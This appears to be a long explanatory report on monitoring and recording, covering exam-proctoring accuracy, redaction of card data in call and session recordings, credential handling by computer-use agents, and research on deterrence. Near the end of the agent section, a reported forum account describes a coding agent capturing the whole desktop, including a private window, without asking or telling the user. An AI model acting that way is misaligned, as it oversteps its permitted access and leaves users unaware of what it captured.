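ProctorU supported its claim with an audit of the University of Iowa, which it said had found that teachers reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions. The public summary, the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), recommends procedures "to consistently review Proctorio alerts" but gives no percentages. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020), a newspaper report on the audit, gives the 14% figure only for courses whose instructors had declined help with reviewing. The auditors looked at online courses in autumn 2019. A central department had offered to review the alerts for instructors, and 73% of them declined. In their courses, 14% of the alerts were reviewed, compared with over 90% in the courses where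 the department did the work.

ProctorU quoted only the lower rate. If the two groups had equal numbers of alerts per instructor, the overall rate would have been about 35%. Comparing the two rates is more useful than looking at either alone, because both groups were at the same university, used the same software, and differed mainly in who was responsible for review. The university responded by making central review the default. This may not have kept the rate above 90%, since the department would have had several times as many alerts to review.

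The time needed for review helps explain why the instructors fell behind. ProctorU estimates that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 takes nine hours. That is under four minutes per student, so the reviewer would have to skip most of each recording. Playing all the recordings in full would take 150 hours. A teacher with several courses might face this workload after every test. In Temple University's advice to its staff, Nyanungo and Rients say that teachers who use Proctorio as a deterrent but never read its reports are misusing it.

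The low review rate does not show whether teachers ignored the software's flags or acted on them without watching the recordings. EFF concluded from it that teachers had been punishing students based on the software alone, perhaps most of the time. But a teacher who never opens a flag may also never act on it, and ProctorU itself called the practice "record-and-ignore". Honest students may lose marks or worse if teachers act on the score without watching the recording, whereas ignoring flags lets cheats escape but does honest students little harm.

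Under ProctorU's new arrangement, software still flags possible problems. A trained supervisor watches each exam live or reviews the recording afterwards, and a second person must confirm any suspicious behaviour before the instructor receives a report. McFarland says this cuts the incidents that reach instructors by 85%, but he does not say how many of the discarded incidents were real. EFF worries that teachers will defer to the company's judgement, though teachers who receive about a seventh as many reports at least have time to check them.

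Exam-monitoring software without live supervisors is still sold. Kent State University removed Proctorio after the spring 2025 semester but offers Respondus Monitor, which has no live supervisors and leaves the instructor to interpret what it flags. Even after a proper review, an honest student can receive something like a reprimand. The University of Iowa's *Sample Messages* includes a letter telling a student whom the instructor has cleared that noise in the room triggered the high suspicion level, and reminding the student to find a quiet, well-lit place next time.

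### A test with planted cheats

In a real exam nobody knows how many candidates cheated, so nobody can work out how many the software missed. To avoid this problem, Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, to sit a test based on a first-year course they had already taken. They asked six to cheat in ways of their own choosing, focusing on technical methods, five to answer honestly but act nervously, and the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam.

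Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated. On its default settings, no recording reached the high suspicion band, and the highest score, 51, belonged to an honest student. The researchers also applied a rule from Eindhoven University of Technology, which recommends that staff always review the 20% of recordings with the highest suspicion levels. Only one of the six ranked that high. A random fifth of the recordings would have included 1.2 of them on average, so the ranking did no better than chance.

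Bergmans and colleagues then used their knowledge of who had cheated to write two stricter sets of weights, one giving more importance to sound and the other to keystrokes. These lifted two more cheats into the top 20%. Finally, they tried to design settings that would expose each cheat individually. For three of the six, no combination worked, because the software had recorded nothing that its scoring could use to distinguish them from honest students.

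People did slightly better than the software. Six staff members reviewed the recordings, one per recording, without knowing which students had been asked to cheat. They watched the whole video if the suspicion level was above 30, looked at the peaks in the report if it was between 21 and 30, and made a spot check if it was lower. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

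The reviewers said that watching an entire recording was so boring that they all clicked on the highlights instead. They therefore looked mostly at the places the software had marked, which were seldom the right ones. They also complained that a laptop camera shows nothing below the chest and that the sweep of the room was often a blur. More hours of review would not have solved those problems, because the evidence was not in the recording, which can happen even at a capture rate of 100% if the camera misses the desk.

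Six cheaters are too few to estimate recall precisely. A program that catches 39% of such cheaters would miss all six about one time in twenty. These cheaters were also unusually capable. They were computing students, they could discuss their plans with one another, and the researchers had steered them towards technical methods. None of them tried anything as obvious as sitting next to a friend and talking, which Bergmans and colleagues accept the software would catch easily. On the other hand, the researchers had left out simpler methods such as paper notes because Proctorio could hardly detect them in an earlier, informal test.

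A Proctorio spokesman, quoted by Motherboard, pointed to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. A larger sample would help only if the researchers knew who had cheated. Most of the other research that Bergmans and colleagues review compares scores in supervised and unsupervised exams, which is evidence about deterrence. They found only two earlier tests of detection, both of other products and both at their own university, where students had also got round the software.

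ExamSoft flagged 80% of exams at the University of Otago in New Zealand, which had asked for broad settings, according to *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem* in the student magazine Critic. With so many exams flagged, a flag alone was almost no help in deciding which videos to watch, so staff relied mostly on the comments that came with the flags. They chose 351 videos, investigated 13 cases further and confirmed ten, or about one for every 35 videos.

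### Errors that fall on some candidates more than others

Before a program can judge where candidates are looking, it has to find their faces. EFF reports that a software researcher tested the face-detection model Proctorio used and found that it "fails to recognize Black faces more than 50 percent of the time". Face detection is different from facial recognition, which compares a face with a stored photograph to confirm who someone is. Proctorio says it does not use facial recognition, but this does not address failures to detect a candidate's face.

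Proctorio told the senators that it had "not verified a single instance" in which its monitoring was less accurate because of a student's skin tone, hairstyle or religious dress. This could be true and still not be reassuring, because a company that waits for individual complaints may verify very few. The researcher's test is also limited, since it measured one component of the software and not the flags that candidates received. A missed face might lead to a flag for leaving the room, or to nothing if the program finds the face again a second later or the teacher has given that event no weight. The result is a good reason to expect uneven flagging, but it does not measure how uneven the flagging is.

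Suppose that two groups of 500 candidates each contain ten cheats, and that the software flags half of the cheats in both. It also flags 5% of the honest candidates in the first group and 15% of those in the second, where it often loses track of candidates' faces. In total, it flags about 30 people in the first group and about 79 in the second, including five cheats in each. An honest member of the second group is three times as likely to be flagged. A teacher who looks only at the number of flags might also wrongly conclude that the second group cheats more than twice as often.

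Careful human review would remove most of the false flags, but only if someone does it and the suspicion level does not influence their judgement. A university could measure the problem by having reviewers judge a random sample of recordings from each group without seeing the suspicion level, then comparing how often the software had flagged the honest ones. It would need to know the candidates' skin colour or ethnicity.

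Health conditions can also lead to false flags. EFF criticises ExamSoft for not addressing disabilities that involve repetitive movements in its response to the senators. It also reports that some candidates with diabetes, who may need food or insulin during an exam, were in effect told that a flag was unavoidable. Students who are never flagged can worry about false flags too. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 American undergraduates who had taken exams with Proctorio and found anxiety about being wrongly flagged.

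### The California bar exam of October 2020

California's bar exam went online for the first time in October 2020. The State Bar of California counted 9,301 candidates, 8,920 of whom sat it remotely with ExamSoft's software. In December, the State Bar disclosed that 3,190 of the remote candidates, or 36%, had flagged recordings. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) lists food, mobile phones and looking off-screen among the reasons.

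It is unclear how much people contributed to these flags. ExamSoft told the senators that trained human reviewers look at the video and that a second person settles discrepancies, but press reports attributed the flags to artificial intelligence. If the reviewers examined the recordings first, they forwarded a very large number of weak cases.

The State Bar sent 432 candidates a formal notice of a suspected violation. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of them, claimed that the notices went out before any person had reviewed the files. According to the State Bar's account in ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*, staff reviewed the flagged videos first, and managers then reviewed those of everyone who received a notice. The managers looked for "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, so a candidate they cleared may still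 have broken the rules.

By 8 January 2021, California bar officials had upheld 47 notices, and six were pending. ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that they had not upheld another 376. These figures sum to 429, three fewer than the usually reported number of notices. With either total, the upheld cases amount to 1.5% of the flagged candidates and 11% of those who received notices.

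Even among the 47, not all cheated in the ordinary sense. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), their offences included leaving the camera's view, having an electronic device in the room, and having food or drink. Forbidding phones within reach is reasonable, but a phone's presence does not prove that the candidate used it. The software and reviewers found breaches of the exam's rules, but the published figures do not show how many candidates obtained answers dishonestly.

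The process was hard on people whom the State Bar later cleared. They received their notices in December, after they had finished the exam. According to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*, candidates who contested a decision would have their scores held back until the hearings and appeals were over. They also could not sit the next exam, in February, and several law school deans asked the State Bar to let them. A California official said in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* that, given the number of applicants, more than 3,000 flags "was not alarming". This makes sense if a flag is only a request to look at a video, but the candidates had learned from the news that a third of them were under review for possible cheating.

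Other states held remote bar exams in the same month, and ABA Journal collected their figures.

| State | Remote candidates | Candidates investigated or sent notices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 | 4.8% |
| Texas | 1,116 | Fewer than 20 | Under 1.8% |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 | 0.25% |
| Florida | 2,186 | "Relatively small number" | Not disclosed |

California's share was 19 times New York's. An investigation is not quite the same as a notice, but candidates in the two states are unlikely to have differed so much in honesty. Greg Sarab, whose company makes bar exam software but had pulled out of the October exam, attributed the difference to each state setting its own rules of conduct and interpreting the reports in its own way. One state may treat a glance off-screen as harmless while another sends a notice. The low share of flags that proved correct in California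 therefore resulted partly from the State Bar's own rules.

These figures don't measure how many violations the software missed. Estimating that number would have required reviewing a random sample of the 5,730 Californian candidates without flags. In a letter before the exam, the California Supreme Court (2020) supported the State Bar's plan to have ExamSoft destroy candidates' personal data as soon as possible, keeping some of it only for those who received notices. The court wanted to reduce the risk of a leak, which is a good reason, but deleting the recordings of unflagged candidates also removes the only evidence for estimating the software's recall.

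### Exam bodies that have gone back to exam halls

Some institutions gave up on remote exams well before AI assistants became a common way to cheat. In June 2021, the national body that writes much of the American bar exam ruled out remote testing for February 2022, saying that remote exams "create challenges for exam security and uniformity" (Daily Journal, *National bar examiners say no remote testing next February*, 2021). Uniformity was a fair concern after the differences between states in October 2020.

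Universities have also cut back on proctoring software for reasons other than how well it detects cheating. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* explains that the university decided not to pay for a campus-wide program because use had fallen, licences had become too expensive, and the software had harmed students' experience of learning. The university's business school kept Proctorio for the 2024–25 academic year.

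AI assistants have weakened remote supervision. Cheating students used to need a knowledgeable friend or time to look up each answer, and both tend to leave traces such as a second voice or a long pause. An assistant can silently produce a complete answer in seconds. Proctoring software mainly scores signs of getting help, so it probably has fewer to detect than in 2020, when it missed all six students who cheated in the Twente study.

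In March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) ended most of the remote exams it had introduced during the pandemic. ACCA has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students, according to The Accountant. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that safeguards could no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. ACCA reached this view after reviewing its remote supervision. Press accounts describe a sharp rise in misconduct but give no numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from AI.

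The change means more travel for candidates. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students reported that Northern Ireland had one exam centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Others thought a minority of cheats had spoiled remote exams for everyone. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) says candidates can still sit remotely in exceptional circumstances, such as a medical need or the lack of an exam centre. There should be few enough of these candidates for a person to watch each one live, which would remove the backlog of unopened flags. However, a live supervisor would see no more of the desk than the webcam does.

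## Pausing and redacting recordings to protect card numbers and passwords

When a customer pays by card over the telephone, the call handler hears the card number and types it into a form. A complete recording of voice and screen would contain nearly everything a thief needs. Many organisations therefore redact their recordings, which means removing or masking sensitive data during capture or afterwards.

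Redaction can conflict with a duty to keep full records. Suppose a client phones a British investment firm, orders units in a fund and pays by debit card. The firm has to record the order and keep the recording for five years, but card industry rules forbid it to keep the card's three-digit security code once the payment has gone through. The recording therefore has to leave out the code and include everything else.

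### What the card rules forbid

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, publishes the standard, but companies' banks and the card brands enforce it.

The standard lets a company keep the card number, the customer's name and the expiry date if it needs them, but the company must make the stored number unreadable, for example by encrypting it. Security codes, PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe are "sensitive authentication data", which only card issuers with a business need may keep after a payment is approved. WithPCI's *3.3.1.2 The card verification code is not stored* reproduces the rule on security codes from version 4.0.1 of the standard. The rule covers encrypted codes too, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are merchants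 allowed to request card-verification codes/values from cardholders?*. Merchants ask for the code to check that the customer has the card, and it would be much weaker evidence of that if thousands of recordings contained it.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* applies the ban to sound files. The council says a company should first try to keep the code out of the recording and, if it can't, delete the code as soon as the payment is authorised. If a real technical or business constraint prevents deletion, the company needs other safeguards, including a yearly risk assessment and controls that stop people from searching the recordings for codes. The council adds that PCI DSS does not override laws on keeping recordings, so the investment firm could comply with both, but it would have to justify the codes it kept.

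Those safeguards can make recordings nearly useless for routine review. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Protecting Telephone-Based Payment Card Data* (2018) suggests moving the recordings to a system with no network connection, locking them away, requiring two people to open them, and retrieving one call at a time. A supervisor who samples eight calls a month from each call handler could hardly work this way. Software that transcribes every call for scoring poses a bigger problem, because it turns each spoken code into searchable text.

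### How each method works and fails

The simplest method is a pause button. The call handler takes the order, pauses the recorder, asks for the card details, types them in and starts the recorder again. According to the council's guidance, call handlers commonly forget to pause, which leaves the card number and perhaps the security code in the file, or forget to resume, which leaves the rest of the call unrecorded and may break a law that requires the recording.

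Because of the first mistake, the council recommends regular checks, preferably weekly, that recordings contain no card data. By the sampling formula, if call handlers forget to pause in 2% of payment calls, a random check of 100 of those calls has an 87% chance of including at least one such recording. If they forget in 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, although a centre that takes 10,000 payments a month would still be storing card details from ten of them. If a check finds one card number, the centre still has to search for the others.

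Software can instead pause the recorder automatically when the call handler clicks on a payment field or opens the payment screen, and restart it when they click "submit" or move to the next screen. Call handlers then don't have to remember to pause, but the method relies on everyone following the expected steps. A customer may start reading out their card number before the payment screen is open, or a call handler may type it into a notes field because the payment page is slow. The council warns that any way around the normal process makes the pause ineffective.

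In keypad entry, the caller types the card number on the telephone while still talking to the call handler. Each key makes its own tone, and anyone with the right equipment can convert the tones back into digits. A masking device therefore replaces them with a flat tone before they reach the call handler and the recorder, and the call handler's screen shows asterisks. The whole call can then be recorded without capturing the number.

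The main technical fault is "DTMF bleed", named after the technical term for keypad tones. Some devices take a moment to recognise a tone, so the beginning of it gets through before the masking starts. The council recommends testing the signal regularly when the device is on the company's premises. Some callers can't use a keypad, for instance because of a disability, and centres may have to take their details by voice. Masking would also fail if a caller read the digits aloud while pressing the keys. Companies can bypass the call handler by passing the caller to an automated line or sending a link to a payment page.

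Muting the audio doesn't hide a card number on the display, so screen recordings need their own protection. One option is to mask the payment field itself, so that a screenshot captures only asterisks. Another is to store the full image and black out the card details during playback for everyone except managers. Masking at playback limits who sees the details, but the file still contains them, so it does not make storing a security code compliant with PCI DSS.

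Finally, a company can remove the data from the stored file, which requires software to find the digits and delete them there and in every backup. This software can make the same two kinds of error as software that flags calls. If it misses a code, the code stays in the archive. If it deletes every spoken three-digit number to be safe, it also deletes the amount of a £250 refund that a reviewer wanted to check.

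Some organisations restrict access instead of redacting. The IRS's *Contact Recording (CR) for Taxpayer Assistance Centers (TAC)* (2010), a privacy assessment of the recorder in its walk-in offices, acknowledges that recordings of voice and screen may capture Social Security numbers and dates of birth. To protect this data, the IRS limited who could open the recordings, logged access, erased the recordings on a schedule and provided no way to search them by taxpayer. Managers could still compare an employee's answer with the account on the screen, which heavy redaction might have hidden.

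### What the gap costs a reviewer

The methods differ in how much of the session they leave for a reviewer. The table assumes that a pause stops both audio and screen recording.

| Method | Who in the centre still gets the card number | What a reviewer can still check about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, by hand or by software | The call handler | Only what both sides say before and after it |
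| Keypad entry with masked tones | Nobody, if the screen is masked too | The whole conversation and the amount on the screen |
| Masked screen field, caller speaks the number | The call handler, and anyone who plays the audio | The whole conversation and the amount on the screen |
| Removal from the stored file | The call handler, and anyone who opens the file first | Everything the software did not remove |

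Pausing a recording to protect a card number also leaves out everything else said or done during the pause. Suppose a call handler tells a customer that a trial is free, pauses the recorder, and then quickly mentions that the card will be charged £30 a month. The recording contains the promise and the customer's thanks, but not the condition. If the customer complains, the company cannot prove what anyone said about the £30. The screen recording also doesn't show the call handler choosing the payment plan.

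Pausing also does not prevent theft by the call handler, who hears and types the full number. The council warns in its guidance that staff can copy card details into a notebook or a phone. A pause protects customers from people who open the archive later, but it also leaves no recording of what the call handler did with the details. For centres that take spoken numbers, the council describes a separate secure room where staff write on wipeable boards instead of paper and may not bring personal devices. An entry system or a video camera monitors who goes in, and the company normally keeps those records for at least three months.

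A manual pause lets the person under review control the recorder. A call handler can press the button before insulting a customer or offering a deal that the company forbids, and to a reviewer the gap looks like a payment. This takes one click, whereas traders who moved to private phones needed a second device and a willing contact. An automatic pause is harder to misuse, although someone could still trigger it by opening the payment screen without taking a payment.

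A log of the pauses could expose much of this misuse without storing any card data. It would need to record when each pause began and ended, who or what triggered it, and which call it belonged to. The council wants companies to log all interaction with recordings, but its advice on pausing relies on supervisors listening to calls and does not mention logging the pauses.

The payment system keeps its own record of attempted payments, so a centre could compare that record with the pauses, much as accountants compare a robot's entries with suppliers' statements. If a payment has no matching pause, the recording probably contains the card details. A pause with no attempted payment may mean that the customer couldn't find the card or changed their mind, but if most call handlers have about ten of these a month and one has 40, a supervisor should listen to the conversation before and after each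 pause and perhaps ring some of the customers. The comparison would not catch the call handler who mentioned the £30 charge, because that pause matched a real payment, though an unusually long pause would be a weak clue.

Keypad entry avoids most of these problems because the recorder never stops. The council advises centres that must keep recordings to consider technology that records the full call but keeps card data out. The centre has to pay for the equipment, though, and still needs a pause or a secure room for callers who can't use it.

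### Passwords in robot logs and website recordings

Software robots handle fewer spoken secrets, but they sign in to other programs. If a robot's password is written into its instructions, anyone who can read the instructions can see the password. A credential vault avoids this by encrypting the stored password and releasing it only when the robot needs to sign in. Microsoft offers two such vaults for its computer-use agents, one in Power Platform and one in Azure Key Vault.

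Logs need similar care. A developer who turns on more detailed logging for a UiPath robot to investigate a fault may fill the log with customers' details, and may leave it on after the repair. When a robot signs in, the log can record which credential it used without recording the password, which is enough to trace a mistake to an account.

Recordings of website visitors show how hard it is to mask data in screens that keep changing. Session-replay scripts are small programs that website owners add to their pages to record visitors' keystrokes, mouse movements and the pages themselves. Another company stores the recordings, and the owner plays them back to find confusing pages. *No boundaries*, a November 2017 Princeton University study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, reported scripts from seven such companies on 482 of the 50,000 most popular websites. They called this a lower bound because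 many scripts record only a sample of visits.

The researchers then tested six of the services on pages of their own. All six automatically excluded password fields, but they identified these fields by type. Some login boxes designed for phones use an ordinary text field to show the password as the user types it, and the services recorded those passwords. At least one real website sent passwords to a replay company even if visitors never submitted the form.

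The recording service FullStory excluded any field that a website's developers had labelled as a card number. On one page of the clothing shop Bonobos, the field lacked this label, so the page sent the full card number, expiry date and security code to FullStory as the customer typed. No service automatically hid what the page displayed, as opposed to what visitors typed.

Website owners could mark further items for removal by hand, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens did so extensively. On one page it hid the patient's name, the doctor's name and the quantity of medicine but not the name of the drug. An earlier page had already revealed the patient's name, so anyone with the recording could link the patient to the drug. Walgreens had strong legal reasons to protect this data, and Englehardt and colleagues expected smaller sites to do worse. Any change to a page could also break its redaction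 rules. Playback created another risk because three of the companies showed recordings on unencrypted web pages.

A few months later, the analytics company Mixpanel found that it had been collecting passwords by mistake. According to CIO Dive, the company attributed this to a March 2017 change to React, a widely used code library, which caused React to copy the contents of password fields to a place where Mixpanel's tool picked them up. A website could therefore start leaking passwords without any change to the recorder. Mixpanel said it had fixed the fault, but Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan found in *No boundaries for credentials* that the corrected version still collected passwords on some sites. They concluded that scripts of this kind have no foolproof way to avoid collecting them.

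According to Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton blog that published it, the research led to many fixes by browsers, websites and the recording companies. But *Every Keystroke You Make* (2025) describes other research that found FullStory, Hotjar and Yandex collecting email addresses, telephone numbers and chat messages on hospital websites.

Englehardt and colleagues thought it safer to mask everything that a visitor types and then allow only items known to be harmless. With this default, forgetting to label a field hides too much instead of exposing a password. Two of the services already masked all typed text. For a robot that enters invoices, the same default would hide the amount, which a reviewer needs to see. The robot's team would have to allow the amount and invoice number explicitly and check after every redesign that they were still visible.

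### What computer-use agents do with passwords and card numbers

Unlike a website recorder, an agent that works from screenshots needs the images to do its job. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for its browser agent, explains that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working enters the screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automatic safety check. Anthropic advises people not to use the agent on sensitive sites and suggests a separate browser profile without access to bank or health accounts.

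The help page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, but also lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need the user's confirmation. A user could reasonably be unsure which rule applies to a card number.

Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes how Claude can log in to websites through the password manager 1Password. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login Claude has requested. If the user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, 1Password fills in the password itself. 1Password says Claude stops reading the page until this is finished, which makes it an automatic pause run by a separate program. 1Password then checks that the page shows no password, and clears the form if the login failed. Claude knows which login it used but not the password. The feature is still in beta and does not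 support credit cards.

OpenAI has changed its approach several times. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, its earlier product asked the user to take control of the browser at a login page and captured no screenshots until the user handed control back. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of July 2026 the replacement could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and would stop if a task required either.

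That changed on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI now describes a pause at the login page while a second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving away a password. The user then types their username and password into a separate form, which sends them straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that it does not store them and that the model never sees them.

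The browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck points out that whoever holds the stored sign-in can enter the account without the password. Hiding the password also doesn't hide what is in the account, since the agent reads whatever it opens after the login, such as a bank balance.

OpenAI gives less detail about card numbers. It tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation and says that ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before making a payment. The secure form it describes is for signing in. A user can take over the cloud browser to complete a step, but OpenAI's help page does not repeat the earlier product's assurance that screenshots stop while the user is in control. A cautious user would therefore finish the payment in their own browser.

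Microsoft says its agents' passwords are never visible to the AI model. The session record shows screenshots alongside the credentials the agent used, so a reviewer can see which account it signed in to. Microsoft avoids much of the problem of recording card numbers by saying the tool is not intended for financial transactions, though customers may not always follow that advice.

These protections work only if the agent captures what its developers expect. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a June 2026 post by a user on OpenAI's forum, reports that when a tool for taking screenshots of a single page timed out, the company's coding agent, Codex, took a screenshot of the whole desktop instead, including a private window. The user wrote that Codex neither asked permission nor notified them, and that they found the image only by scrolling through the transcript. Nobody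 appears to have confirmed the account independently. If it is accurate, pausing the recording at the login page would not have helped, because the private window had nothing to do with the task.

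## Whether recording works by deterrence or by detection

Contact centres commonly review about 1% of a call handler's calls, and banks kept the LIBOR messages for years before anyone acted on them. How much this limited use of records matters depends on whether recording works by deterring misconduct or by detecting it.

If recording works by deterrence, a low review rate may be enough. People who know they are being recorded cannot tell which sessions a reviewer will open, so they have to behave well in all of them. In a call centre that reviews one call in a hundred, most of the benefit would then come from the 99% of calls that nobody reviews. Extra reviewers would cost money and find little, because there would be little to find. The centre could uncover no fraud and still get good value from recording.

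If recording works by detection, the same centre has learned almost nothing. People stop thinking about the recorder if it never leads to consequences for them or their colleagues. Many faults aren't deliberate. A call handler who gives wrong tax advice usually believes it is right, and the threat of a check won't teach them the correct answer. Somebody has to find the mistake before a supervisor can correct it or the organisation can contact the customer. Deterrence also has no effect on a software robot, and may have none on an AI agent. On this view, a recording that nobody opens is useful only if a dispute arises.

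### When cheating pays

Economists usually describe deterrence with a simple comparison. A person cheats when

gain > perceived chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a call handler earns $5 for each sale and can enter a sale that never happened. If they think the company catches one false sale in 20, and being caught would be as bad for them as losing $60, a false sale costs them $3 on average, which is less than the $5 they gain. If being caught were as bad as losing more than $100, the average cost would exceed the gain. This calculation depends on the call handler's estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the true chance.

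The true chance of getting caught is often tiny. A centre that reviews 1% of calls and notices 60% of the faults in them catches 0.6% of false sales, so the penalty would have to be worth more than $833 to deter a $5 fraud. Losing a job can easily cost that much. The chance of getting caught also grows with repetition. A call handler who enters 20 false sales a month has an 11% chance of getting caught in any month and a 76% chance over a year. A low review rate is therefore a plausible deterrent to habitual cheating but a poor one to a single act with a large reward, such as leaking a client's order.

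Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, call a person who behaves this way a "rational cheater" and fit two other types of people into the same model. Some have a conscience that makes cheating unpleasant whatever the odds. Others have poor impulse control, so a penalty that may come months later hardly affects them. In words, their condition for one more false claim is roughly

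bonus × chance that the claim goes unchecked > added risk of dismissal × value of keeping the job, reduced for delay + cost to conscience

Checks make cheating less profitable, because the company deducts any false claims it finds from the bonus, and riskier, because it may eventually dismiss the person. If the model is right, fewer checks should lead to more cheating, mostly by people who could easily find an equally good job.

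### Secret changes to the rate of checks

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested this at an American company whose call handlers phoned people to ask for donations to non-profit organisations. The company had 16 sites, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that the study involved 768 employees. Call handlers received a basic wage and a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before it collected the donations, so a call handler could profit from inventing a pledge.

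To discourage this, staff at headquarters rang some donors back within hours. They counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said they had only wanted information. Each week the company told call handlers and their supervisors how many bad calls it had found and deducted them from the bonus. Call handlers were told about the checks when they were hired. They were never told how many calls were checked, but they could guess from the deductions.

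Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over 60 weeks, the company had reduced the share of pledges it checked at every site from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. On 1 June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites. At the other four, it raised the rate to 25% so that it could measure cheating accurately, but passed on only a random part of the results. To call handlers, the rate appeared to be 10%, 5%, 2% or 0%, depending on the site. The company assigned these apparent rates at random and changed three of them after eight weeks. Neither the call handlers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

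The table shows how many extra suspicious pledges there were per 100 verified ones in the week after each reported rate, compared with weeks when the rate was 25%. The average over the whole period was about two per 100.

| Reported rate of checks | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 verified, all 16 sites | The same, four experimental sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
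| 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

At a reported rate of zero, the ratio of suspicious to verified pledges rose by 0.03, against a mean of 0.02. The estimate is imprecise, and the true rise could be from about 0.01 to 0.05, but it is hard to explain as chance. The company was checking more pledges at those sites than before the experiment and finding the false ones, but it wasn't telling anybody. Neither the checks nor the warning that new staff received was enough to hold cheating down once the deductions stopped.

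The other rows offer some support for the deterrence view. Reducing the rate from 25% to 10% made little difference, and a reported rate of 2% seems to have prevented most of the cheating that appeared at zero. The 5% row doesn't fit the pattern. Twelve sites moved to 5% on the same day, so anything else that changed that summer could have raised their figures. In an alternative analysis of all 16 sites, a 5% rate had about as large an effect as a zero rate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that giving no feedback is bad than that giving a little is nearly as good as giving a lot.

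### Who cheated more

Many call handlers did not react to the change. Nagin and colleagues had surveyed staff at the four experimental sites just before it. At the site with the zero rate, 16 of the 39 people surveyed made more suspicious calls in the second week of the experiment than in the first. They were not necessarily all reacting to the change, because 9 of 27 also made more at the site where the rate stayed at 10%, and some people's numbers will rise in any week. The zero-rate site also started with about 2.1 suspicious calls per person, against 0.8 at the other three, before staff could have known about the change. The site-level estimate of 0.03 is more reliable, because it compares each site with its own earlier record.

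At the zero-rate site, 21 people made at least one suspicious call in the first week that the company detected but did not report. They averaged 5.3 suspicious calls the following week, while their colleagues averaged 0.7. Across the four sites, each unreported suspicious call was associated with about 1.3 more a week later. Part of this association exists because people who cheat one week tend to cheat the next. When the researchers compared each person with their own other weeks over the 14 weeks, the figure fell to 0.15. It was about 0.7 when they used only the differences created by the assigned reporting rates, which comes closer to measuring cause and effect. They found no comparable pattern for donors who had changed their minds, so bad luck doesn't explain the result.

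Staff reacted quickly, some within a week or two. Nagin and colleagues explain how they could have worked it out. At a true rate of 10%, a call handler who makes four false claims a week among 120 good ones has about a 25% chance of a week with no deductions, since some honest pledges also look suspicious, so one such week is weak evidence of a change. The chance that three such colleagues all have a week with no deductions is only 1.6%. If they compare notes and find that they did, they have good reason to think the checks have stopped.

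The survey also asked whether the company cared about its staff, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among people with a below-median opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious call was associated with 1.6 more the next week, compared with 0.9 among the rest. But the prediction about job prospects failed. People who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job responded more strongly than those who thought it would be easy (1.3 against 0.7), although they had more to lose. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of them expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor impulse control. Fear of dismissal does not seem to be what kept these call handlers honest. The weekly deduction is a more likely explanation. People with one suspicious call in the week before the experiment earned about $41 a month more than those with none, a small but real sum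 equal to 5% of average pay.

The experiment can show only so much about recording, because the company checked by telephoning donors, not by reviewing recordings. A donor who never pledged can say so, but a reviewer may miss the fault in a recording. Staff saw the result as a number on their pay, with no argument about listening skills or tone. The misconduct was also unusually simple, with a clear reward and a clear test, and the business had high staff turnover and paid wages close to what many could earn elsewhere. A reviewer judging whether a trader meant to manipulate a price has a much harder job. Still, the zero-rate site is the closest parallel to many of the systems organisations run, because staff whose recordings nobody opens get the same feedback as staff at that site did.

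### Software that watched the tills

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied a system that works more like recording. It covered 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searched the ordering system's records for signs of theft by waiting staff, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. Managers received a weekly report that named the employee. The program flagged only cases too blatant to explain away, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant.

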